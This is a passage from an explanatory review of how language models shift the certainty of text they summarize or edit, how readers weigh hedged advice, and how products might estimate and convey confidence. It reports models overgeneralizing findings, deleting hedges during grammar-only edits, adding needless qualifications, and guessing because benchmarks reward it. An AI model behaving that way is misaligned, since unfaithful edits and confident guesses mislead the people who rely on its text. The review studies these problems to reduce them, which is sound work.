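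Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one broad conclusion of this kind. When simply asked to summarize the abstracts, ChatGPT-4o produced 65 summaries with such a conclusion and Llama 3.3 70B produced 89, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced only 31. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full medical articles with summaries that experts wrote for a medical journal's digest. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries.

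Adding "do not introduce any inaccuracies" to the prompt roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion overall. ChatGPT-4o's count of broad conclusions rose from 65 to 80 and DeepSeek's from 46 to 87, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracy makes it more likely, much as people told not to think of something tend to think of it, but they did not test this. Their result is compatible with the success of the instruction to preserve certainty, because that instruction names the property to keep, while a general request for accuracy does not specify what accuracy requires.

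Peters and Chin-Yee counted a change of tense as an overgeneralization even when most readers would take the two sentences to mean the same thing, and they did not check whether the broader conclusions were true. The newest models they tested are from early 2025, so the individual scores are weak evidence of how current products perform.

The two studies also differ on temperature, a setting developers control that determines how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad conclusions at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, and recommend low settings. Belem and colleagues found that reducing the temperature from 1 to 0 increased certainty distortion, mostly upward. The studies used different models and tasks, so a low temperature might reduce overbroad conclusions but still make distortion of hedges worse. Designers shouldn't rely on it for either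 purpose without testing their own product.

### Polishing and light edits

People who relay an answer may want only a small improvement, such as corrected grammar. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can make only such small changes. The researchers used 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, which the students had revised after receiving expert feedback. Three models revised the same first drafts with the same feedback, under instructions ranging from a general revision to minimal or grammar-only edits. The researchers then measured how far each revision moved an essay, using software that represents texts with similar meanings as nearby points. The students' revisions moved the essays a little, in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction. The shift was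 still large when the models had been told to make minimal edits.

In one draft, the student concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars" because the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks. When asked for a grammar edit, a version of Claude Haiku deleted "perhaps". It also reversed the reason to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, so the reason no longer supports the conclusion.

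That example shows that a light edit can remove a hedge, but Abdulhai and colleagues did not count how often this happens. Their distances measure every kind of change in meaning. The expert feedback also covered content, so even a model told to fix only grammar was given suggestions that went beyond grammar.

Newer models may do better at plain polishing. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers. When asked only to polish, none of the models added more unsupported qualifications than the authors had used. In a closer test of six models, polishing softened 3% to 11% of the authors' claims, with Claude Opus 5.5 at the low end. The study's main measures cover softened and retracted claims, so they don't show how often polishing made a claim stronger.

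The results changed when the request invited the model to judge the content. When asked to make a paragraph "scientifically accurate", GPT-6 Astra softened 31% of the claims and retracted 6.6%, stating that the retracted claims had not been shown or were true only in a narrower form. Asking for text that would hold up under peer review had about the same effect. Many such changes were justified. Two doctoral students checked 58 claims against the full papers, focusing on those that GPT-6 Astra appeared to have retracted when asked to address reviewers' likely concerns. Both thought the model had changed 48 of the claims, and they agreed that 28 of the changes were warranted and 10 were unnecessary. But they judged most of the extra qualifications they checked to be redundant.

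An intermediary who asks a model to "make sure this is accurate" may get back text that is more or less certain than the original. The models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested mostly broadened their claims in response, while GPT-6 Astra narrowed them. Narrowing a well-supported answer could leave a customer with needless doubt about it. Unless the intermediary gives the model new evidence or lets it search for some, any change in certainty rests on the model's own judgment of the text.

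### Why models change certainty

Belem and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. Distortion rose when they removed the randomness from word choice, so randomness isn't the cause. Shortening explains only part of the distortion. Shorter rewrites were more likely to sound surer, presumably because hedges are easy to cut. But even among news rewrites within one word of the original length, several models made roughly half of the sentences more certain.

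Belem and colleagues also tested whether models strengthen claims they believe and weaken claims they doubt. They asked the model how far it agreed with each scientific finding, then compared its answer with how it had changed the finding's certainty. The two were almost uncorrelated (about −0.1). Belief could still matter for more contentious material. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) uses documents containing false or controversial claims, and argues that alignment training, which shapes how a model behaves toward users, leads models to override requests for a faithful summary. That would mostly explain why models weaken claims, but in Belem and colleagues' results, models more often strengthened them.

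There is more evidence that models follow genre habits. The same models distorted the same scientific sentences 5 to 27 percentage points more often when they rewrote them as news than when they paraphrased them. Several replaced "These studies provide evidence that" with "Researchers have discovered", a standard opening in science journalism. The comparison shows that the requested genre affects certainty, but it doesn't show that models learned the habit from journalism. News style also can't explain why certainty changed so often in plain paraphrases.

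The remaining possible explanation is preference training, in which developers adjust a model toward answers that people rate highly. If raters mark down hedged answers, models could learn to sound decisive, including when they rewrite text. Belem, Peters, Abdulhai and their colleagues all raise this possibility, but none tested it. A direct test would compare one model's rewrites of the same texts before and after preference training.

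Of these causes, the requested genre is the easiest for an intermediary to control. A model is less likely to change how certain an answer sounds when asked to correct the spelling than when asked to turn the answer into a punchy announcement.

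## How readers weigh confident and hedged advice

The harm from losing a hedge depends on how the final reader would have used it. Psychologists have long studied how people use such cues through experiments in which one person advises another, and more recent experiments have tested AI answers in a similar way. Participants received the advice directly and were told who or what had given it. A final reader gets the advice secondhand and often doesn't know its source, so applying these results to relayed text requires some inference.

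### Weight on advice

In a judge-advisor experiment, a participant (the judge) makes an estimate, sees an advisor's estimate and then gives a final one. Weight on advice measures how far the judge moved toward the advisor:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a customer expects a repair to cost $200, and the shop emails her an estimate of $300. If she then budgets $260, her weight on the advice is (260 − 200) / (300 − 200) = 0.6. The weight would be 0 if she ignored the email and 1 if she adopted its figure. If the email had said "possibly $300" and she had budgeted only $220, the weight would have been 0.2.

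A high weight is appropriate only if the advice is good, so a useful hedge lowers the weight people give to bad advice more than the weight they give to good advice. Measuring this weight also requires people to make a first estimate, which they can't sensibly do on a subject they know nothing about. Some experiments with AI answers therefore use hard yes-or-no questions and count how often people agree with the AI.

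### Confidence and track records

People tend to assume that a more confident advisor knows more and is right more often. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, call this the confidence heuristic. In three experiments, students evaluated two fictional financial advisors who judged how likely various stocks were to rise. One advisor was fairly well calibrated, and the other was overconfident and gave more extreme judgments. The students tended to prefer the overconfident one. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), an early account of this research, two-thirds of them would have hired that advisor, even though both had been right about the same number of stocks. In the third experiment, an advisor's confidence also affected how many of their judgments the students thought were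 correct.

People may prefer confident advisors without following their advice more closely. Earlier experiments found confident advisors more persuasive, but their confidence often went along with accuracy, so people may have been right to follow them. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) varied confidence and accuracy independently. They asked 184 people to guess the weights of ten people from photographs and to revise each guess after hearing from a fictional advisor. Some advisors claimed about 95% confidence and others about 30%. Some were right about all of the first five photographs and others were wrong about all five. Participants learned the true weight after each of these. For the last five photographs, they were told neither the advisor's confidence nor the true weight, which let the researchers measure how much influence each advisor kept.

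When participants could see advisors' mistakes, confidence helped only the accurate advisors, and confident but inaccurate ones received low credibility ratings. In a second study, where participants either got no feedback or had to pay for it, confident advisors had more influence whether or not they were accurate. People were also less interested in buying data on an advisor's past performance if the advisor sounded more confident.

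Sah and colleagues built on experiments in which Tenney and colleagues (2007, 2008) gave participants descriptions of eyewitnesses. An error badly damaged a confident witness's credibility but did much less damage to a witness who had been unsure. Tenney and colleagues concluded that people assume a speaker is well calibrated until they have evidence otherwise.

A final reader rarely gets that evidence about an AI. The customer who asked about water damage sees one email and may not find out for months that the warranty excludes it. If she does, she will probably blame the employee who signed the email. She may distrust chatbots, but she can't apply that distrust to a text she believes a person wrote. The second study suggests that she will also be less inclined to look into a claim that sounds certain.

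### What hedging costs the sender

An employee might worry that customers will think less of them for sending a hedged answer. Price and Stone's results partly support this, since students judged the better calibrated advisor less favorably. But the type of hedge mattered in Gaertig and Simmons's *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), where participants predicted uncertain events after receiving advice, and then rated the advice or chose between advisors. They thought less of advisors who said they were "not sure", but did not penalize advisors who confidently gave uncertain advice, such as a probability, a range, or a statement that one outcome was more likely than another. When choosing between two advisors, they tended to pick the one who gave uncertain advice.

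The two sets of results partly conflict, because Price and Stone's less popular advisor was also giving likelihoods rather than admitting ignorance. This may be because Price and Stone's students saw two advisors judge the same stocks and took the bolder judgments as a sign of better information. A customer reading a single email has no bolder answer to compare it with. Hedging therefore seems to reduce credibility when it makes the sender sound unsure of themselves, but the evidence that it does so in general is weak.

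This distinction creates a problem for relayed text. If a chatbot writes "I'm not sure, but the warranty probably covers water damage" and an employee pastes the sentence into an email, the "I" now refers to the employee. The employee appears to be admitting a gap in their own knowledge, which is the kind of admission that counts against advisors. They therefore have a reason to delete it, even if they don't want to mislead anyone.

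Timing also encourages employees to delete hedges. An employee who deletes one sounds more competent immediately, but suffers for it only if the statement proves wrong and the customer finds out. If such statements are right 60% of the time, deleting the hedge leaves a 40% chance of a confident error, which would hurt the employee's credibility more than a hedged one. A colleague at the next desk will probably discover the error, but a customer who never files a claim won't, so the incentive to delete hedges is greatest where recipients are least likely to discover mistakes. This is an inference from studies of how people judge advisors, none of which observed intermediaries deciding which hedges to keep.

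### Hedged answers from an AI

Hedges can strongly affect whether people use an AI's answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers that began "I'm sure it's" 88% of the time, but only 4% of the time when answers began "I'm not sure, maybe it's". Phrases with similar meanings had different rates, such as 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's". The published rates are all multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. That is enough to show the difference between "sure" and "not sure", but too few to rank phrases with similar rates.

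In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges in a more realistic setting. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of which were wrong. The researchers had adapted these from real Copilot answers collected in July 2023. One group saw answers without hedges. In two other groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in an impersonal form ("There is uncertainty, but it seems..."). The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

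| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy compared with no hedges. People who saw no AI answers were slightly more accurate still, but the AI in this experiment was no more accurate than a coin toss.

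Randomly placed hedges probably helped because they prompted people to look elsewhere. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the unhedged ones. A first-person hedge raised participants' accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong, and lowered it only from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. Readers who search can discover which hedged answers are wrong. For a final reader who doesn't search, a hedge helps only if the model puts it on claims that are more likely to be wrong.

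Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges have stronger effects than impersonal ones, but their evidence is mixed. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy. When hedged and unhedged answers were compared within each group, impersonal hedges produced the larger drop in agreement, from 84.7% to 70.9%, and the drop for first-person hedges was not significant.

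The difference was clearer in willingness to use the system, which only first-person hedges reduced. Participants who saw first-person hedges were also more likely to attribute them to the AI's limitations (20.7%, compared with 7.4% for impersonal hedges), while those who saw impersonal hedges more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. This resembles Gaertig and Simmons' distinction between an unsure advisor and uncertain advice, although here people were judging a search engine rather than a colleague.

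### Explanations, length and moderate hedges

AI answers usually come with an explanation, which may make a reader more confident without helping them spot errors. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people across several experiments to judge how likely a model's answers were to be correct. They compared these judgments with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer, which users don't normally see.

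One of their measures was the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but the confidence of people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.6. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the models' information about which answers were doubtful. On multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right.

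These models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) are now outdated, and so is the measured size of the overestimate. The researchers also chose questions to cover the full range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Participants might have judged a more typical set of answers more accurately.

The effects of wording and length probably depend less on the model. In further experiments, people read answers that described the model as "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", with a long explanation, a short one or none. They were more confident in answers with surer wording or longer explanations, but the longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 on this with long explanations and 0.57 with none, which is not a meaningful difference.

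When someone relays an AI's answer, what they cut can therefore affect the final reader's confidence in two ways. If they keep a long explanation but drop the "not sure" at the start, the reader will be more confident both because the explanation is long and because the hedge is gone. Keeping the hedge and cutting the explanation will have the opposite effect, even if the answer is right.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's wording always matched its internal confidence, by analyzing only the responses in which the two happened to match. People's confidence became better calibrated and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to find the right one. A final reader may be in the same position,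 although she can ask someone or put off a decision.

Some evidence suggests that users like moderate hedges best. In a 2025 experiment, Xu, Song and Lee had 156 people play the word-guessing game Codenames with advice from a simulated language model. Advice that expressed medium uncertainty led to higher trust, satisfaction and performance than advice that expressed high or low uncertainty, regardless of how accurate the advice was.

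At most, the experiment suggests that a moderate hedge won't put users off when there is reason to hedge. If every answer sounded moderately unsure, readers could no longer use the hedges to tell which claims to doubt.

### Readers in other languages

Readers may give the same hedge less weight in another language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual speakers each for French, German and Japanese. Each participant saw 30 trivia questions in English and 30 in the other language, each with the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "It is most likely". For each question, they chose whether to use the AI's answer or look it up themselves later.

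Participants relied on very confident answers 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. The Japanese speakers were also more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English. Hedges are more common in ordinary Japanese, so readers may treat them as politeness or habit. GPT-4o also hedged often in Japanese, where 59% of its expressions of confidence were weak. The additional hedges did not protect readers, because readers discounted them.

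Rathi and colleagues also estimated the risk that a reader relies on a confident answer that is wrong. They multiplied the reliance rate by the share of the model's very confident answers that were wrong:

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers rely on very confident answers | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o's very confident answers that are wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
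| Estimated risk | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

The error rates date from 2024 and come from exam questions, while the reliance rates come from trivia, so the estimates assume that readers are equally likely to rely on right and wrong answers. The absolute figures are out of date, but the difference in how people read hedges doesn't depend on a particular model. When someone passes on an English answer in Japanese translation, even a faithful translation of "I think" may leave the final reader more confident than the original would have.

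Rathi and colleagues also point out that people tend to rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones. For example, "The answer is Tarawa" can be more persuasive than "I'm certain it's Tarawa". An intermediary who deletes a hedge usually leaves a plain statement, so the final reader can take the claim as settled even though the intermediary added no words of confidence.

### Uncertainty about words, steps and whole answers

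A product can also show uncertainty outside the sentence, with colors, scores or diagrams. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three such displays in an experiment with 192 people, who answered eight hard medical questions with the help of prepared AI answers. Half of the answers were wrong. A control group saw the answers alone, and the other groups saw the same answers with one of these displays:

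- token-level: red highlighting on individual words, darker where the model had been less sure of the word;
- relation-level: a diagram that divided the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty score;
- output-level: one uncertainty score for the whole answer.

Highlighting words made people agree with the AI more often (73.0%, compared with 67.4% in the control group), whether its answers were right or wrong. One possible reason is that highlighting a few words makes the rest look reliable. Word probabilities are also a poor guide to truth, since a model may give a word a low probability only because a synonym would fit equally well, and give a false date a high one. Some participants found the highlighting useful for deciding what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

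The diagram and the single score did not change agreement, but they made people less confident in their own final answers. The diagram also reduced checking. People who saw it clicked the AI's links on an estimated 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the control group, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. None of the displays improved accuracy, which ranged from 61.7% to 65.7% across the four groups.

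The answers and scores came from GPT-4o mini, an old model. Its scores were often overconfident, and the researchers deliberately left them mostly unadjusted. Better scores might have helped people more, but the experiment still shows that more detailed uncertainty information doesn't necessarily make people more careful.

### Whether confidence signals replace checking

The drop in checking supports an objection to the whole idea of designing answers with accurate confidence. If an answer shows how reliable it is, people may feel they no longer need to check it. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that their participants used the diagram as a form of "internal verification" in place of outside sources. This would be especially harmful for relayed text, because the diagram disappears when the intermediary pastes the answer into an email. The final reader would then get an unchecked claim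 without the diagram that had discouraged the intermediary from checking it.

However, the effect may be specific to the diagram, which laid out arguments on both sides and may have made the answer look complete regardless of the scores. One participant said they hadn't checked because the tool had summarized "all key information". Neither the highlighting nor the single score significantly reduced checking, and the first-person hedges that Kim and colleagues tested led people to report more searches. In Biswas and Lin's chat logs, visible checking was also slightly more common after uncertain answers.

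An AI product may lead people to check less even when it gives no confidence signals. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people AI recommendations for everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment. The AI first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. These people spent less time reviewing the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including ones that broke a stated requirement.

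A common reply to the objection is that careless intermediaries wouldn't have checked anyway, so a confidence signal has little checking to replace. The checks people do make may not catch much either. In a pilot for the experiment on clarifying questions, 21 people each reviewed an answer with a factual error, and only one spotted it. In the experiment on uncertainty displays, people who saw the diagram checked far less than the control group but were about as accurate (64.6% versus 65.7%). The checks they skipped seem to add little accuracy, at least on medical questions that were hard for everyone.

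The reply can't be true of all intermediaries, though. The control group clicked links on more than half of the questions, although checking was easy because the links and a search box were right in front of them. Most people in Kelley and colleagues' survey said they check at least sometimes. A confidence signal could discourage these people from checking, even if it makes no difference to those who never do.

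Whether confidence signals do more good than harm therefore depends on how many checks they prevent and how many hedges reach the final reader. Suppose intermediaries receive 100 wrong claims from a model. Without signals, they check 30 and catch 15, so 85 wrong claims reach final readers without a hedge. With signals, they check only 20 and catch 10, but the model has hedged 60% of the 90 wrong claims they pass on. If half of those 54 hedges survive, 63 wrong claims arrive without a hedge, fewer than without signals. If only one in ten survives, about 85 do, the same as without signals. These invented numbers show how signals can help intermediaries without helping final readers.

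An experiment could settle the question by tracking answers through to their final readers. Researchers would give people who already use AI at work the same answers with and without confidence signals, and ask them to write to a real recipient. They would first record how often each person normally checks answers, and would log searches made outside the chatbot without putting a search box beside the answer. They would then count the errors these people caught and measure how strongly recipients believed the rest. If people who rarely check behave the same either way, and the signals make their recipients better calibrated, the reply is right about them. If the signals lead regular checkers to check less and pass on more unhedged errors, the objection holds for that group, and a product would need to prompt them to check as well as show its confidence.

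## Deciding what to state, what to hedge and what to leave out

A hedge that reaches the final reader is useful only if hedged claims are wrong more often than unhedged ones. A chatbot therefore needs to estimate how likely each claim is to be right and use that estimate to decide whether to state the claim, hedge it or leave it out.

### Estimating a model's confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model for a probability along with its answer, or to have it reread the finished answer and judge whether it is true. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites work by Kadavath and colleagues, who found that larger models can evaluate their own answers and are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Answers to questions at work are often harder to rate because one answer may contain several claims. The model's rating is also generated text, so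 a model that has learned to sound sure may report high confidence for the same reason.

Another method estimates confidence from token probabilities. A model writes in tokens (words or parts of words) and calculates a probability for each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" shows how strongly the model favors answer B. Steyvers and colleagues used this kind of measure, and it separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. It is less useful in ordinary prose, where a low probability may only reflect a choice between synonyms.

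Developers can also ask a model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. A product that compared the answers would have had good reason to show none of them.

Longer answers rarely match word for word, so Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, had a second model check whether each new answer contradicted a given sentence in the first one:

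confidence in a sentence = 1 − (answers that contradict it / new answers)

If 5 of 20 new answers contradict "the warranty covers water damage", the model's confidence in that sentence is 75%.

Comparing repeated answers takes more compute and only reveals errors that vary between them. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 every time, although there is only one. At least one of those wrong answers must have come up five or more times, so an agreement score would have made it look fairly credible.

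Whichever method a designer uses, someone needs to check how well the estimates are calibrated, for example on a few hundred past questions from the product's own customers. If only 75% of the claims rated at 90% are right, the product should treat a rating of 90% as 75%.

Designers can also predict some of a model's errors. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that models tend to get facts wrong when they follow no pattern and appear rarely in training text. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A small shop's warranty terms are probably this kind of fact, so a model may get them wrong unless it is given the document.

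### How well hedging words match confidence

A model may have usable information about its own uncertainty and still choose its hedges badly. Liu and Cohan tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They told each model to answer briefly and, when uncertain, to use at most one hedge per sentence. For each hedge that a model used often enough, they averaged the model's confidence, measured by agreement, across the sentences containing it. A model could pass this test even if it used "perhaps" differently from people, as long as it used the word for a consistent level of confidence.

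Models used hedges fairly consistently within one set of questions. A model's average confidence when it used a hedge predicted its confidence in new sentences with that hedge to within 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. When Liu and Cohan applied the averages from one set of questions to another, the error grew to between 12 and 29 points. A "probably" in an answer about history may therefore reflect a different confidence level from a "probably" in an answer about medicine.

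Different hedges also stood for similar levels of confidence. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the typical spread in confidence between hedges was only 8% of the average. If its hedged and unhedged sentences averaged 80% confidence, most hedges would fall within about 6 points of that. Models' confidence in individual answers varied much more, generally from 0 to 100%. Larger models used each hedge more consistently across tasks but distinguished less between hedges.

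Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order from one set of questions to the next. On a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.86 and Qwen3 32B scored 0.88. But these rankings included "no hedge" as a category. Without it, the scores fell to 0.39 and 0.27, so much of the apparent consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging.

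Prompting did not fix this. Liu and Cohan told four of the models that they were good at sensing their own uncertainty, an approach that had brought models' hedging closer to human usage in earlier work, but the differences between hedges became smaller in all four.

These results suggest that an intermediary who changes "possibly" to "probably" loses little of the information in the hedge, while one who deletes the word loses most of it. They also suggest that designers shouldn't let the model choose its hedges. It is safer to estimate confidence separately and use the estimate to decide which claims to hedge.

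*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes one way to turn such an estimate into words. It builds a list of phrases that run from complete ignorance to certainty, collects confidence scores for each phrase and fits a distribution to the scores. A product with a 60% estimate could then look for a phrase that usually conveys about 60%. Models suggested the phrases and wrote the sample sentences, so a designer would still need to check the list with human readers.

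Liu and Cohan's study mainly compares hedges with how consistent the model's answers are, and consistent answers can be wrong. It also predates the models released in autumn 2026, which may hedge better or worse.

### How often models guess, and why

A model can respond "I don't know" instead of hedging a guess. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures how often models do this. The firm gives each model 3,000 open-ended questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It then calculates a "hallucination rate" by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model answered wrongly, partially or not at all. The calculation leaves out correct answers, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are wrong.

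Leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at their highest effort settings. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Newer models don't always guess less. GPT-6 Astra brought the rate down from 92% to 51% on an earlier version of the test (Artificial Analysis, 2026), but its successor guesses more often.

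When people pass text on, the number of wrong answers matters more than the rate. The table below shows that number per 100 questions, calculated from the published scores. The last two columns show scores with one point and four points subtracted, respectively, for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right − wrong | Right − 4 × wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 46 | 40 |
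| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 54 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 48 | −4 |

Claude Opus 5.5 gives the most right answers, so it ranks first if there is no penalty for errors, but it ranks last by a wide margin if each error deducts four points. Someone who checks every answer might reasonably prefer it, while someone who forwards answers unread would do better with either Gemini model.

The test has no separate category for hedged wrong answers, so some of these guesses may have come with a warning. Artificial Analysis also removed questions that had become too easy, so everyday error rates are probably lower. Scores have still improved quickly. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models gave right answers only slightly more often than wrong ones.

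Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because developers optimize them for tests that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right is therefore worth 0.1 points on average, and a model that always guesses outscores one with the same knowledge that answers "I don't know" when uncertain. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing an invented fact.

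"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that test instructions state a confidence target, t. A right answer would score one point, "I don't know" would score zero, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. With a target of 80%, a wrong answer loses four points. If a model has probability p of being right, answering scores p − 4(1 − p) points on average, which is more than zero only if p is above 80%.

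Their argument explains why models would learn to guess, but it doesn't measure how much guessing comes from tests and how much from other parts of training. It also depends on which scores developers care about, and those have begun to change. The latest version of Artificial Analysis's main index (2026) gives 10% of the weight to factual accuracy and 5% to avoiding wrong guesses, so admitting ignorance now helps a model's score, though knowing the answer still helps more.

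### A rule for doubtful claims

A penalty of this kind assumes that the reader sees the answer as the model wrote it. For relayed text, the decision also depends on whether the hedge will survive. The rule below illustrates how these considerations fit together. Nobody has tested it in a product. For each doubtful claim, let

- p be the chance that the claim is right;
- b be its value to the final reader if it is right;
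- s be the chance that its hedge survives relay;
- k be the harm if it is wrong and the reader takes it as fact;
- h be the harm if it is wrong but the reader also sees the hedge.

The model should include the claim, with its hedge, when

p·b > (1 − p)[(1 − s)k + s·h]

The left side is the expected benefit. The term in square brackets on the right is the average harm of a wrong claim, over cases where its hedge is lost and cases where the hedge is kept.

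Suppose the chatbot assigns a 60% probability to the warranty covering water damage. A right answer is worth 1 to the customer, so the expected benefit, before subtracting any harm, is 0.6. A wrong answer does 4 units of harm if she takes it as fact, because she may pay for a repair she expected to get free, and 0.5 if she sees the hedge and asks before going ahead.

In Graeber and colleagues' retelling experiment, people mentioned reliability at all about a third of the time. If hedges survive at that rate, the expected harm is 0.4 × (⅔ × 4 + ⅓ × 0.5), or about 1.13, and the chatbot should leave the claim out. If the chatbot words the hedge so that it survives 90% of the time, the expected harm falls to 0.34 and the claim is worth including. Expected harm equals expected benefit when s, the hedge's chance of surviving, is about 0.71.

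The same numbers show how sure the model needs to be before it includes a claim:

| Chance that the hedge survives | Average harm if the claim is wrong | Include the claim if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.00 | 80% |
| 33% | 2.83 | 74% |
| 71% | 1.50 | 60% |
| 90% | 0.85 | 46% |
| 100% | 0.50 | 33% |

The first row is the same as Kalai and colleagues' test with a four-point penalty. In the rows below it, better wording allows the model to share more uncertain information without doing more harm than good.

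A hedge can also reduce the value of a claim that is right. A customer might book a repair after reading "covered" but put it off after reading "probably covered". Suppose a right claim is worth 0.7 instead of 1 when its hedge reaches her. The hedge then lowers the claim's value by 0.3 if the claim is right and raises it by 3.5 if it is wrong. If p is the probability that the claim is right, hedging is better than stating the claim flatly when 3.5(1 − p) > 0.3p, or when p is below about 92%.

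The value of s doesn't affect this comparison, because a lost hedge has the same effect as no hedge. But s does affect whether the claim should appear at all. With these numbers, a model whose hedges survive 90% of the time would state claims flatly above 92%, hedge them between 54% and 92%, and leave out the rest. If only a third of its hedges survived, it would leave out everything below 76%.

### Guessed values and misleading omissions

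Every number in the rule is a guess, so the rule is less precise than it looks. No study has measured s for an AI's answer that someone passes on to a real reader, and p is only as accurate as the model's confidence estimate. The chatbot also lacks information about who will read the answer and what they will do with it. Small changes in these numbers can reverse the decision. If the harm of a wrong claim read as fact were 2 instead of 4, the warranty claim would break even with only a third of hedges surviving. Designers can still use the rule to compare broad types of claim, such as prices, dosages and opening hours, without calculating a value for each sentence.

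More seriously, the rule assigns omission a value of zero, but leaving something out can mislead. If a customer asks what the warranty covers and the answer lists everything except water damage, she will probably conclude that water damage isn't covered. Suppose this false impression has a value of −0.6. Including the claim about water damage at a 33% survival rate has an expected value of about −0.53, which is now slightly better than leaving it out.

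Often the best solution is for the AI to state what it couldn't confirm, as in "I couldn't confirm whether the warranty covers water damage." This sentence is true whether or not the warranty covers it, so it doesn't need a hedge. An intermediary may still delete it, but the customer might then notice that her question wasn't answered and ask again. She might not notice if the answer lists many other things.

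Warnings need separate treatment, because leaving out a true warning can do far more harm than giving a false one. Suppose charging a wet phone has a 10% chance of badly damaging it. If a true warning does 10 units of good and a false one does 1 unit of harm, the expected benefit is 1 and the expected harm is at most 0.9. The warning is worth including even if any hedge is lost when it is passed on, although the customer may then overestimate the risk. A product that drops every claim below a fixed level of confidence would leave this warning out.

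Leaving out too much also makes a tool less useful. Kalai and colleagues point out that a good answer must be comprehensive as well as accurate. If a chatbot keeps declining to answer, the employee may switch to one that guesses.

### Narrowing, looking up and asking

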